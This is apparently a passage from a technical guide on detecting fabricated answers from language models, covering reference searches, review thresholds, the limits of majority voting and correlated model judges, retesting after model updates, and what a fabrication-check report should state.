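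A failed search is weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues searched three databases for each reference. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database wrongly flagged 73% of the real ones. Flagging only those missing from all three cut this to 5%, but the share of false references caught fell from 84% to 25%, because many false references had a real title but wrong details. The person or program doing the search therefore has to compare the details as well.

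Passing the question to a larger model helps only if that model has learned the answer. Pishehvar and colleagues found that both models were wrong on 72% of a small trial sample of PopQA's obscure facts, and concluded that the questions needed a search instead.

Human review is the most expensive option, and reviewers' time limits how low the threshold can be set. At three minutes each, 205 flagged answers take more than ten hours to check. Raising the threshold to seven disagreements leaves 95 flagged answers, which take under five hours, but 50 fabricated answers then go unchecked.

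Taking a majority vote among the samples cannot replace any of this. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) explains that agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, while a vote finds the most common one. Neither checks whether the answer is correct. If a model gives the right year 45% of the time and one wrong year 55% of the time, a vote among five samples picks the wrong year 59% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples does so 84% of the time.

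Voting works when errors are scattered. If the wrong answers are split evenly among three years, none can have more than a third of the probability, so any year with more than a third must be right. But the tester can learn how errors are distributed only from questions with known answers. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests of models that read charts, the errors were often concentrated on one or two answers. Training one of the models on its own majority answers lowered its accuracy in all five attempts.

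Adding other models as voters helps less than adding independent voters would, because the models' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 provided as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, and ten judges with that correlation would provide less information than two independent ones. The same applies to a panel of models that labels the test set.

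### Testing again after an update

A threshold applies only to the model and settings that the tester used to choose it. Darshan and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream on 347 questions that both got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied, so replacing one model with the other would change how many errors the check could catch.

A model's false alarm rate can change even when its name stays the same. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026. They reached the model through an outside service under a name that wasn't tied to a fixed version, so the service may be the cause. Rewording the instructions changed false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points across the models they tried.

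The tester should therefore keep a labelled set of questions and rerun it whenever the version, prompt, temperature, number of samples or search tool changes, and at regular intervals if the provider can update the model without notice. The tester has to label the new answers but can reuse the answer key if the facts haven't changed. The set has to be large enough to reveal a change. A rise in false alarms from 15% to 20% is clear with 900 sound answers but could easily be chance with 90. If the users' questions change, the tester needs new questions too.

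### What to report

A report on a fabrication check should state:

- the exact model version, the service that ran it and the dates;
- every wording, including the instructions and any search results in the prompt;
- the number of questions, and of runs for each wording;
- the temperature and any top-p limit;
- how the tester scored agreement, grouped answers by meaning and treated refusals;
- which reliability coefficient the tester used, and which sources of variation it counts as error;
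- a 95% interval for the coefficient and for each error rate;
- the threshold, the share of labelled answers that were fabricated, and the detection and false alarm rates by topic and popularity, next to those of the best cheap baseline.
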